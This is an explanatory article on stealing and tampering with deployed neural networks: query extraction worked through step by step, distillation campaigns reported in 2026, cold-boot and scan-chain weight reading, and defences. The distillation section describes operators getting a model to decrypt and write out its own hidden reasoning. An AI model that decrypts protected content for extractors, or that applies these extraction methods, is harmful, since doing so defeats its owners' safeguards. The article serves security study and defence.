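# Hardware protection of neural networks against theft and functional attacks

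## Two kinds of attack on a deployed model

Hardware protection of neural networks is the branch of computer security that deals with the chips and memories on which trained networks run. It aims to stop people from copying a network without permission or making it give wrong answers. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training sets the network's weights, a large set of numbers that, together with its architecture (the number, type, size and connection of its layers), determine what it computes. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the network without paying for the data, engineering and computing time behind it. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi's *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) cites an estimate that this cost exceeds $100 million for a model such as GPT-4.

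Companies run their networks in data centres, where many customers share the machines, and in cars, cameras and factory sensors, where strangers can reach them. Chips can provide some defences, such as encrypted memory, but others have to come from how developers train the model or from the service that sells access to it.

### Where a model sits on an accelerator

Engineers call the use of a trained network inference, and write it as

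y = f(x; W)

where x is the input, W the weights, f the computation that the architecture prescribes, and y the output. For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and y a list of scores, one for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by its own portion of W, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, for instance replacing negative values with zero. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. An accelerator, a chip built for this arithmetic, does it with many small units working side by side.

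Suppose a security camera labels what it films with categories such as "person", "car" and "empty". Its classifier has 25 million weights of 8 bits each, about as many as the widely used ResNet50, so W takes up 25 MB. The camera's accelerator has only 2 MB of on-chip memory, which can hold at most 8% of W at once, and less in practice because intermediate results need room too. All of W is therefore stored in off-chip memory, usually DRAM, on a separate die connected to the accelerator by a set of wires called a bus. For each image, the accelerator fetches a portion of W, computes with it, then overwrites it with the next portion. At least 23 MB of weights cross the bus for each image.

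Real devices work in much the same way. Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for such devices, has roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory for weights, but the executable program uses part of that first, according to Coral's documentation, *Edge TPU Compiler*. ResNet50 does not fit, so it has to be run in segments. *Collaborative Processing for Multi-Tenant Inference on Memory-Constrained Edge TPUs* (Ng, Hanafy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip's software runs the segment already in memory, swaps in the next one from the host computer and repeats until the network is finished. In the paper's measurements of networks too large for the chip, this swapping took between 20.2% and 62.4% of the total time.

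Weights must also be stored when the power is off. The device in *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface with Low-Latency On-Device AI* (2026), which processes nerve signals, keeps its larger models in external flash memory, copies them to external DRAM at start-up and reads them from there during inference. If the camera does the same, flash and DRAM each hold a complete copy of W, while only fragments pass through the accelerator. The input x comes from the image sensor, often through the same DRAM, and the computation happens inside the chip.

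### Theft and its measures

Model theft means obtaining W or the architecture without permission, or building a substitute g that behaves like f. Someone who reads all the weights out of the camera's flash, and knows the architecture, has an exact copy. A substitute trained on the camera's answers is only more or less like the original, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways of judging it:

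accuracy of g = share of inputs on which the top label of g(x) is the true label

fidelity of g = share of inputs on which the top label of g(x) is the top label of f(x)

A substitute's accuracy and fidelity can differ. Suppose the camera labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A substitute that also labels 90 correctly has the same accuracy, but if its ten errors are on different images, it agrees with the camera on only 80. A substitute with perfect fidelity repeats all ten of the camera's mistakes.

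Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the thief wants. A competitor who wants a product to sell cares about accuracy and would rather not inherit the original's mistakes. Someone preparing a further attack wants fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance.

Functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible x, is stricter than high fidelity on ordinary inputs, but it still does not determine the weights W. In a network whose layers replace negative values with zero, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron, along with its bias (a constant added to the sum), and halving all the weights leading out leaves every output unchanged. Many sets of weights therefore compute the same function, and an attacker cannot tell which set the model uses through any number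 of queries, but can by reading its memory.

A trained substitute tends to fall well short of equivalence with the original model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original training data and settings, yet fidelity peaked at 93.4% because both training runs involved randomness. A reported fidelity of 92% may therefore be close to the maximum for this method.

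### Functional attacks and their measures

A functional attack makes a deployed model give wrong outputs, outputs chosen by the attacker, or no output at all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more narrowly in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, for an adversarial attack optimised over a set of inputs instead of one input at a time. In a model that computes y = f(x; W), an attacker can interfere with the input x, the weights W or the computation itself. For example, a printed pattern on a burglar's jacket changes x, flipped bits in the camera's DRAM change W, and a brief dip in the supply voltage disrupts the computation.

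These changes last for different lengths of time. An altered x spoils the answer for the images that contain the alteration, and a voltage dip spoils whatever the chip was calculating at that moment. A flipped bit in W can affect every image that follows. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey led from MIT, that inference accelerators do not normally update the weights, whereas during training later updates can often repair the damage. Restarting the camera would reload W from flash and undo a flip in DRAM, but a change in the flash itself would survive the restart.

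In *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, Rahaman, Paria and colleagues name three outcomes of hardware attacks: severe loss of accuracy, targeted misclassification and denial of service. Each outcome needs its own measure.

Accuracy lost is the model's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. An attacker who wants to wreck a model tries to reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing. The targeted error rate is the share of chosen inputs that get the label the attacker wants, such as pictures of one particular burglar labelled "empty". An attack can achieve a high targeted error rate while reducing overall accuracy by almost nothing, so the owner's routine tests are unlikely to reveal it. Lost availability is the share of requests that get no answer in time. If the camera has to label ten images a second and an attack slows it to two,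 eight in ten images go unlabelled.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and unauthorised use

Security engineers traditionally sort harms under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or results) and availability (the system answers when its users need it). Theft breaches the model's confidentiality. Functional attacks breach integrity if they make the model give wrong answers, and availability if they stop it from answering. Lee and colleagues organise their survey this way and also treat users' inputs as confidential, since a medical image can be as sensitive as the network that reads it. NIST uses nearly the same categories but puts model extraction under "privacy compromise" rather than confidentiality.

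Standards bodies set separate provisions for these properties, and some are stronger than others. ETSI's European specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) requires ("shall") a platform to keep models confidential in storage and in transit. It only recommends ("should") that the platform be able to check a model's integrity before inference and withstand denial of service.

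Unauthorised use, a third concern that overlaps with theft, means running a model, stolen or not, on a device or for a purpose its owner has not allowed. For example, a factory could copy the encrypted contents of the camera's flash onto a thousand extra boards. If every accelerator of that type carries the same decryption key, the factory then has a thousand working cameras without having learned any of the weights. A paying customer who installs the model on more devices than the licence covers is also using it without authorisation, but has not stolen it in the usual sense.

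Defences against unauthorised use try to make a copied network useless to anyone without permission to run it. *Deep-Lock* (2020) transforms a network with a secret key, so that a wrong key yields random classifications. ETSI recommends support for decryption tied to designated accelerators, which it says model providers need most on edge devices. Watermarking hides a mark in a network so that the owner can later prove ownership, but *Older and Wiser* (2024) notes that it does not prevent a thief from using the network for free.

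### One route, either goal

Theft and functional attacks differ in purpose but often target the same hardware, most obviously the camera's DRAM. An attacker can cool the memory, cut the power and read W before the charge in the cells fades. The same cells are also vulnerable to Rowhammer, in which a program activates neighbouring rows of memory so often that bits flip. A probe on the bus can record the traffic or change it. *SeDA* (2025), a design for a protected accelerator, names both model theft and malicious tampering as risks of untrusted memory and buses.

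Some techniques for functional attacks can also be used to steal a model. NIST lists Rowhammer among the ways of extracting a model, and Lee and colleagues describe an attack that injects faults and works out weights by comparing the faulty outputs with the correct ones.

Protecting a route therefore takes more than one method, because encryption hides the weights in DRAM but does not by itself reveal that someone has altered them. An authentication tag, a short value computed with a secret key, makes alterations detectable but does not hide the weights.

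### Where the attacker stands

A remote user can send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of an online service. NIST calls this query access. It is the weakest position for an attacker and also the most common. The camera gives an attacker even less access, because anyone who walks past controls part of the input x but usually can't see the output y.

A co-tenant runs their own programs on the same physical machine as the victim, as is common in cloud computing. Co-tenants cannot open the case, but they share caches, memory or power supply with the victim. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attackers who learn about a neighbour's neural network from the time a shared GPU takes to switch between customers. Lee and colleagues report something closer to a physical attack on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure. A tenant can build a circuit that senses or disturbs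 the voltage in a neighbour's circuit. A data centre therefore can no longer safely ignore an attack just because it normally requires physical access to the hardware.

The owner of the device has physical access to it. The camera's buyer can desolder the flash, clip probes to the bus and measure the chip's power use for weeks. For a cloud customer with a valuable model, the company that runs the data centre is in the same position. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, treat privileged software access, such as an administrator's control of the operating system, as a separate level. This access can make attacks on the accelerator unnecessary because the weights usually pass through the host processor, and an intruder with full control of an unprotected host can read them from the host.

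Someone in the chip supply chain, such as the designer of a third-party circuit block or a factory employee, can add a hardware trojan before the device is finished. A hardware trojan is a hidden circuit that leaks data, falsifies results or drains the battery. If only a rare event triggers it, ordinary testing after manufacture will probably miss it.

A defence is reliable only against the attacker positions its designers considered. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) makes an assumption common in work on protected memory, that the accelerator can be trusted but nothing attached to it can. It excludes adversarial inputs and power and electromagnetic side channels (unintended sources of information). Such a design protects against a camera owner who taps the bus, but not against one who holds an antenna over the chip. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*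 (2026) instead assumes that the accelerator may itself contain a trojan, and uses a small trusted reconfigurable area to monitor the rest.

Large GPUs often have their main memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed bus to tap. Lee and colleagues note that some threat models count this memory as trusted.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as well as their position. NIST calls an attacker who knows everything about the model "white-box" and one who knows almost nothing "black-box", and many real attackers fall somewhere between. Some of the most damaging fault attacks require the attacker to know the weights in advance.

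### How accelerators differ from cryptographic chips

Researchers developed many of these hardware attacks against chips that encrypt data, and the results may not carry over to accelerators. Lee and colleagues argue that accelerators are unusual targets and mostly harder to attack. Their reasons are sound, though several of them also make accelerators easier to attack in some respects.

First, parallel arithmetic makes individual weights hard to isolate, because the power an accelerator draws at any instant is the sum of many multiplications with different weights. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, have since extracted weights from the matrix units of a small Nvidia GPU despite this. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that share slices of the weights or inputs, and modelling the energy of a whole group matched the measurements better than modelling a single thread. The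 attack also used the fact that each weight is applied to many different parts of an image, which gives the attacker several chances to observe it. The target network had only two layers with 32 kernels (small filters) each, far smaller than the camera's network of 25 million weights, but parallelism now seems more likely to make extraction harder than to prevent it.

Regular memory access also helps security in one way and harms it in another. Accelerators follow a fixed schedule with no branches that depend on the data, so the timing of single operations reveals little. But this regularity makes the traffic on the bus easy to interpret. The accelerator writes out one layer's results and then reads them back as the next layer's input. An observer who sees only addresses and timing can therefore find where each layer begins and how large it is, even if the contents are encrypted.

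The camera's weights also contain far more secret data than a cryptographic key, at 200 million bits compared with 128 or 256. Lee and colleagues see this as a reason many attackers settle for the architecture instead of every weight. The figure can overstate the difficulty, however. Horvath and colleagues observe that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, in which case only those weights are secret.

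Networks also tolerate random noise. A few small random errors in W usually change very little, whereas one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. An attacker who flips bits at random will therefore mostly waste the effort, and has to search for the bits that matter. In one attack in the MIT survey, 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to guessing. Tolerance to noise also helps a thief, because a stolen copy with slight errors in some of its weights may work almost as well as the original.

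Finally, the algorithm inside a cryptographic chip is usually a published standard, so an attacker can calculate what the chip should be doing at each step. Networks vary in architecture, numerical precision and how many of their weights are zero, and an attacker may have to discover all of this before going after the weights. This obstacle depends on the design being secret, and if the camera's maker used ResNet50 unchanged, the attacker can look up most of it.

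## Copying a model by querying it

A model calculates its outputs from its inputs and weights, so someone who chooses the inputs and reads the outputs can work out information about the weights. This is called query extraction, and it requires no more access than an ordinary customer has. How much the attacker recovers depends mainly on the model's size and how much detail it returns with each answer.

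### A model with three unknown numbers

The simplest case is a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Suppose an alarm takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and returns the probability p that someone is in the room:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The attacker knows these formulas but not the weights w₁ and w₂ or the bias b. The second formula has an inverse, the logit, which turns a probability back into the sum behind it:

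z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Three queries are then enough to find all three numbers.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output p | Logit z | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | w₂ = 2 − (−1) = 3 |

A model with n features takes n + 1 queries to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) solved the equations given by such queries to copy models on Amazon's machine-learning service with near-perfect fidelity. Copying a classifier for handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

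### Kinks in a ReLU network

A network with several layers has no single formula to invert, but attackers can use a regularity in the most common kind. Its neurons apply ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron is either off and contributes nothing, or on and passes its weighted sum along unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the output changes in a straight line as the input moves, and the line has a kink wherever a neuron switches.

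Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 6) and the next layer multiplies its result by 2. The neuron adds 6x₁ − 8x₂ − 12 to the output when it is on and nothing when it is off. An attacker who moves the input across the point where it switches on sees the slope change by 6 in the x₁ direction and by −8 in the x₂ direction. The ratio of these changes, 3 to −4, is the ratio of the neuron's weights, and the position of the switching point gives the bias on the same scale. The attacker doesn't need to know the scale, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. Finding the sign takes a separate step, because a neuron with all its signs reversed, which switches off at that point instead of on, causes the same change in slope. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can account for its effect and move on to the second.

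In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) copied a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003, so the two were functionally equivalent for practical purposes.

The 2020 attack needs the network's raw scores, but many services return only a label. Attackers can instead look for the decision boundary, where the label changes, for example from "person" to "car". They take one input with each label, test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. The boundary is flat over short distances and bends where it crosses a neuron's switching point, so attackers can learn from the bends much of what they would learn from the kinks in the scores.

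*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) traces the progress of this approach. In 2024 the step that finds the signs still took exponential time. Carlini and colleagues reduced it to polynomial time in 2025, but their method needed 100 to 1,000 bends to determine a sign. On trained networks, Carlini's group tested that step only with access to the internal values. Ito and colleagues instead work out the signs from the geometry of bends the attacker has already collected, usually with no further queries. With 50 bends per neuron, they got 506 of 510 signs right in the later layers of a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

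They then ran the whole attack using only output labels, on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each that they had trained on images of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the agreement rate on real images could be higher or lower.

Other researchers have worked on the remaining bottlenecks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes sorting bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

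Depth may still be a barrier. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack. The attacker has to observe it switching, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. Ito and colleagues infer some of the missing weights from the next layer. Their attack also assumes a known architecture, fully connected layers, high-precision arithmetic and freedom to send any input. The security camera's classifier, with 25 million 8-bit weights in convolutional layers, fits these assumptions poorly and is far larger than the networks that Ito and colleagues copied in full, which have fewer than 15,000 weights each.

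### The final layer of a language model

Large language models are too big for this layer-by-layer method, but their last layer has a weakness of its own. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step its last layer turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

s = Uh

The matrix U has one row for each token but only d columns. The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens while d is 1,000 or 2,000, so the scores can vary in at most d independent directions.

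Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and d is 2. Every list of five scores is a weighted sum of the two columns of U. An attacker who has the lists for two sufficiently different prompts can write the list for any third prompt as a combination of them. In a real model, the attacker collects lists until each new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent lists, known as the rank, equals d. The attacker can also recover U from the lists, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

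In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layers of two models that OpenAI was selling, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. OpenAI's interface showed scores only for the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The team raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until they appeared, then subtracted the increase to get the original scores. They learned that the hidden dimension d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found d for the larger GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The recovered layers were accurate, but the method cannot recover the earlier layers, which are also needed to run a model.

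### Training a substitute

A thief can get a working product without the original model's weights by training a new model g on the original's outputs, a technique called distillation. They send many inputs x to the original f, store each output, and adjust g to minimize the average difference between g(x) and f(x). The two models need not share an architecture. Detailed outputs make the training more efficient. For example, "person 0.62, car 0.35, empty 0.03" shows that the image looked somewhat like a car, whereas the label "person" does not.

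Distillation can be cheap. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30. Such a copy behaves similarly to the original, but randomness in training limits how closely it can match.

A language model's outputs are text, so g learns to write similar text. Developers routinely distil their own models this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive licence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. Both kinds use the same technique, which is one reason disputes about distillation are hard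 to settle.

### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Just Security quotes OpenAI's disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and hid their access behind third-party routers.

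In September, OpenAI described a smaller and more specialised operation. OpenAI's reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and the company hides these steps from customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but gave no technical evidence.

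A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) goes further than either company, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and calling distillation the core of the six firms' development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was public until later in 2025.

Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

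Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the sharpest argument. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, carried a reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Outside researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also pointed to the lack of evidence.

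Xia's dates make it implausible that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers from the start. Moonshot could still have added such answers late in training, or used the older Claude models mentioned in the US advisory. The accusers have a commercial interest, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Anthropic's traffic figures come from its own records and are more reliable than any estimate of how much the traffic improved the accused models.

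### Why memory encryption and enclaves leave this route open

In all these cases the attacker uses the interface that the owner provides. Memory encryption protects the weights from someone who reads the DRAM or taps the bus. An enclave, an isolated area of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner, also protects them while the model runs. But the chip still has to decrypt the weights, compute y and send it to whoever made the query. If the alarm's owner moved the model into an enclave, the model would still return 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881, and the attacker would recover the same three numbers from them.

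The July operation against OpenAI illustrates this, because OpenAI was using encryption. Its service gave customers the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form. Johnson reports that the operators copied the encrypted text into a separate conversation and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI stressed that they had not broken the encryption or entered a database. They did not need to, because they could query a system that was able to decrypt the text.

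Hardware could count queries on an unsupervised device, but a limit that permits ordinary use would still allow an attacker many queries. A camera that labels ten images a second processes 864,000 a day, so the three million queries of the 2020 attack would take about three and a half days. Useful defences therefore have to rely on what the model returns and how the service treats its customers.

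### Less informative outputs

The obvious countermeasure is to round the outputs. If the alarm returned one decimal place, the three answers would be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the attacker would calculate a bias of −0.85 and weights of 1.69 and 3.04 instead of −1, 2 and 3. A patient attacker can get round this by looking for the places where the rounded answer changes. With x₂ at zero, it goes from 0.4 to 0.5 at x₁ = 0.400, where p must be 0.45 and z is −0.201. It goes from 0.7 to 0.8 at x₁ = 1.049, where p must be 0.75 and z is 1.099. Dividing the change in z by the change in x₁ gives

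w₁ = (1.099 + 0.201) / (1.049 − 0.400) ≈ 2.00

Repeatedly halving the search interval locates each point where the rounded output changes to within a millionth in about 20 queries. Rounding therefore forces the attacker to make more queries but doesn't hide the weight. Even if an alarm returns only "person" or "empty", an attacker can find the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 that separates them and use it to reproduce every label.

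An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query, unless the owner always adds the same noise to the same input. Even then, an attack that uses only labels works as before if the noise never changes the top label. Noise that does change the label gives honest users wrong answers. Rounding also removes information that honest users may need. A security guard, for example, may want to treat a 0.55 chance of an intruder differently from a 0.99 chance.

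Language model providers can make copying harder by returning less text, though they cannot round it as they would a numerical score. *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it, which is a good reason to show only summaries. OpenAI also made the hidden reasoning harder to extract. In its automated tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

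Those rates come from OpenAI's own simulated attackers, and real attackers can also ask the model for a substitute for the hidden reasoning. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of a means of supervision. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous system starts to go wrong.

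The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers. According to the advisory, the accused firms already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### Query limits and account monitoring

A limit on queries per account works against a thief with one account, but a thief can spread queries over many. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, and the suspicious prompts OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25 averaged four per user. Any limit low enough to stop such accounts would stop many ordinary customers first.

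Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic describes identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing as signs of a campaign, and has built classifiers to detect them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of detection and enforcement. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

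Resellers make this harder. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. A distiller can also avoid having accounts by buying other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. Companies now share warning signs with one another, which helps against networks that spread their traffic over several providers.

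Monitoring also affects legitimate users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used those programmes. The US advisory lists maximum usage straight after an account opens as a warning sign, which would also fit a start-up on the day it launches a product. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companies' efforts against misuse in general have had mixed success, and that companies have to weigh prevention against easy access.

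### Watermarks and fingerprints

If prevention fails, the owner may still want to prove that a model is a copy. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveys over 190 contributions to this field and divides the methods into watermarks, which alter the model, and fingerprints, which do not.

One kind of watermark hides a string of bits in the weights. The owner picks a secret matrix K and some of the weights, θ, and trains the network to minimise

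task loss + λ × watermark loss

The watermark loss is small when the entries of Kθ have the right signs, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, and λ scales this loss. To check a suspect model, the owner multiplies its weights by K and reads off the signs. An unrelated model would match every bit of a 64-bit string by chance about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts.

A watermark in a model's weights can identify weights that someone has copied from a device's memory. It doesn't work against distillation, because the substitute model has new weights. Checking it also requires access to the suspect's weights, which a rival may not give. A second kind of watermark can be checked by querying the suspect's model. The owner trains the original model to give odd, prearranged labels to a few secret inputs, then later sends those inputs to the suspect's model. But a thief who distils with ordinary images never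 sends the secret inputs to the original, so the substitute may not learn the odd labels.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, addressed this by making the model use the same internal features for the secret inputs as for its normal task. They could then claim ownership of a substitute with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The method reduced accuracy for honest users by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested many watermarking schemes in *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* and found none that was robust in practice against attempts to remove it. Some watermarks also conflict with training against adversarial inputs.

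Fingerprinting doesn't affect honest users, since the owner leaves the model unchanged and looks for inputs close to its decision boundary. Sun and colleagues explain that the ideal test inputs get the same answers from the original and its copies but different answers from models trained independently by others. Such inputs are hard to choose because further training moves a copy's boundary and can change its answers, while independently trained models with similar training data may agree more often than the owner expects.

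The evidence Anthropic described in February used neither method. Anthropic identified the three developers through IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and reports from industry partners, all of which concern who sent the queries rather than what the accused models contain.

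## Reading a model out of the hardware

A model's weights are stored in the device's flash and DRAM and pass briefly through its circuits, so a thief who can reach the device does not have to reconstruct the model from its answers. Copying a file or the contents of a memory chip yields the whole model. Measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions from outside is much harder and usually yields only the architecture. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, classify 81% of the work in this field as concerned with architectures and 19% with weights.

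### Files and working memory

The easiest way to extract a model is to copy it from a phone app, which requires no work on the electronics. An app that runs its own model stores it as a file in the installation package, which anyone can download and unpack. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study that unpacked 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of these and encrypted 19.2%, but the rest could be copied directly. In a later study of three app stores, the share of models with no protection ranged from 34% to 76%. An unprotected file contains both the architecture and the weights.

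If the developer encrypts the file, the app has to decrypt it before running the model. To steal the decrypted model, an attacker needs control of a phone as well as a copy of the app. They start the app, wait for the model to load and copy it from memory with a tool for inspecting running programs. They also need to know how the software arranges a model in memory, which is public for common frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Running the model inside an enclave blocks this method unless the attacker can break into the enclave.

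Some developers compile the model into a program for a particular processor, which leaves no recognisable model file. Copying the model then takes more work but is still possible. Potluri and Koushanfar describe DnD, a tool that recovers the architecture and weights from such a program, whichever compiler produced it. They also describe Hermes, a server attack that recovered the architecture and weights by recording the traffic on the PCIe connection between the host computer and a GPU. The attacker needed access to the connection itself.

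### Cold-boot reading of off-chip memory

An attacker who cannot get software onto the device can target the memory chips instead. A cold-boot attack relies on the charge in DRAM cells fading more slowly when the chip is cold. After interrupting the power, the attacker either restarts the device with their own software or moves the memory to another machine, then copies whatever data remains.

Lee and colleagues describe such an attack on a commercial edge accelerator. The attackers cooled the host processor's memory and forced an abnormal restart. The accelerator communicated with its host through an open-source protocol, so they knew the format of its stored models. They could therefore find the architecture and weights in the copied data, correct the decayed bits and rebuild a working network. Correction matters because the data is so large. If one bit in a thousand decayed in the security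 camera's memory, its 200 million bits of weights would contain 200,000 errors.

The attacker needs only brief physical access to copy both the architecture and the weights. Encrypting the DRAM makes the copy useless without the key.

Memory inside the chip is harder, but still possible, to read. Lee and colleagues report an attack that preserved data in a processor's on-chip memory by exploiting its separate power supply. Researchers have shown this only on general-purpose processors. On the camera's accelerator, one reading would give at most the 2 MB of weights and results present at that moment, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack many times. An attacker with a laboratory can also remove the chip's packaging and touch microscopic probes to its memory or wiring. This works best on accelerators that store weights in non-volatile memory, which retains them while the attacker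 opens the package.

### Test interfaces

Manufacturers link many of a chip's registers (small stores for values in use) into a line called a scan chain so they can test the finished chip. In test mode, an engineer stops the computation and shifts the registers' contents out through a debug port, one bit at a time. Some devices leave the factory with this port still active so that engineers can test them in the field.

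Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, use it to read each neuron's output directly. Take the neuron from the query attack, which computes max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 6). An attacker who does not know these numbers tries three inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Register | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 6 | starting point |
| (5, 0) | 9 | w₁ = 9 − 6 = 3 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | w₂ = 2 − 6 = −4 |

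The bias is then 6 − 3 × 4 = −6. The register gives the exact values of the weights, whereas queries alone revealed only their ratio and required a separate step to find the sign. For later layers, the attacker uses a solver to find an input that switches on just one neuron in the previous layer, so that only one unknown weight affects the reading.

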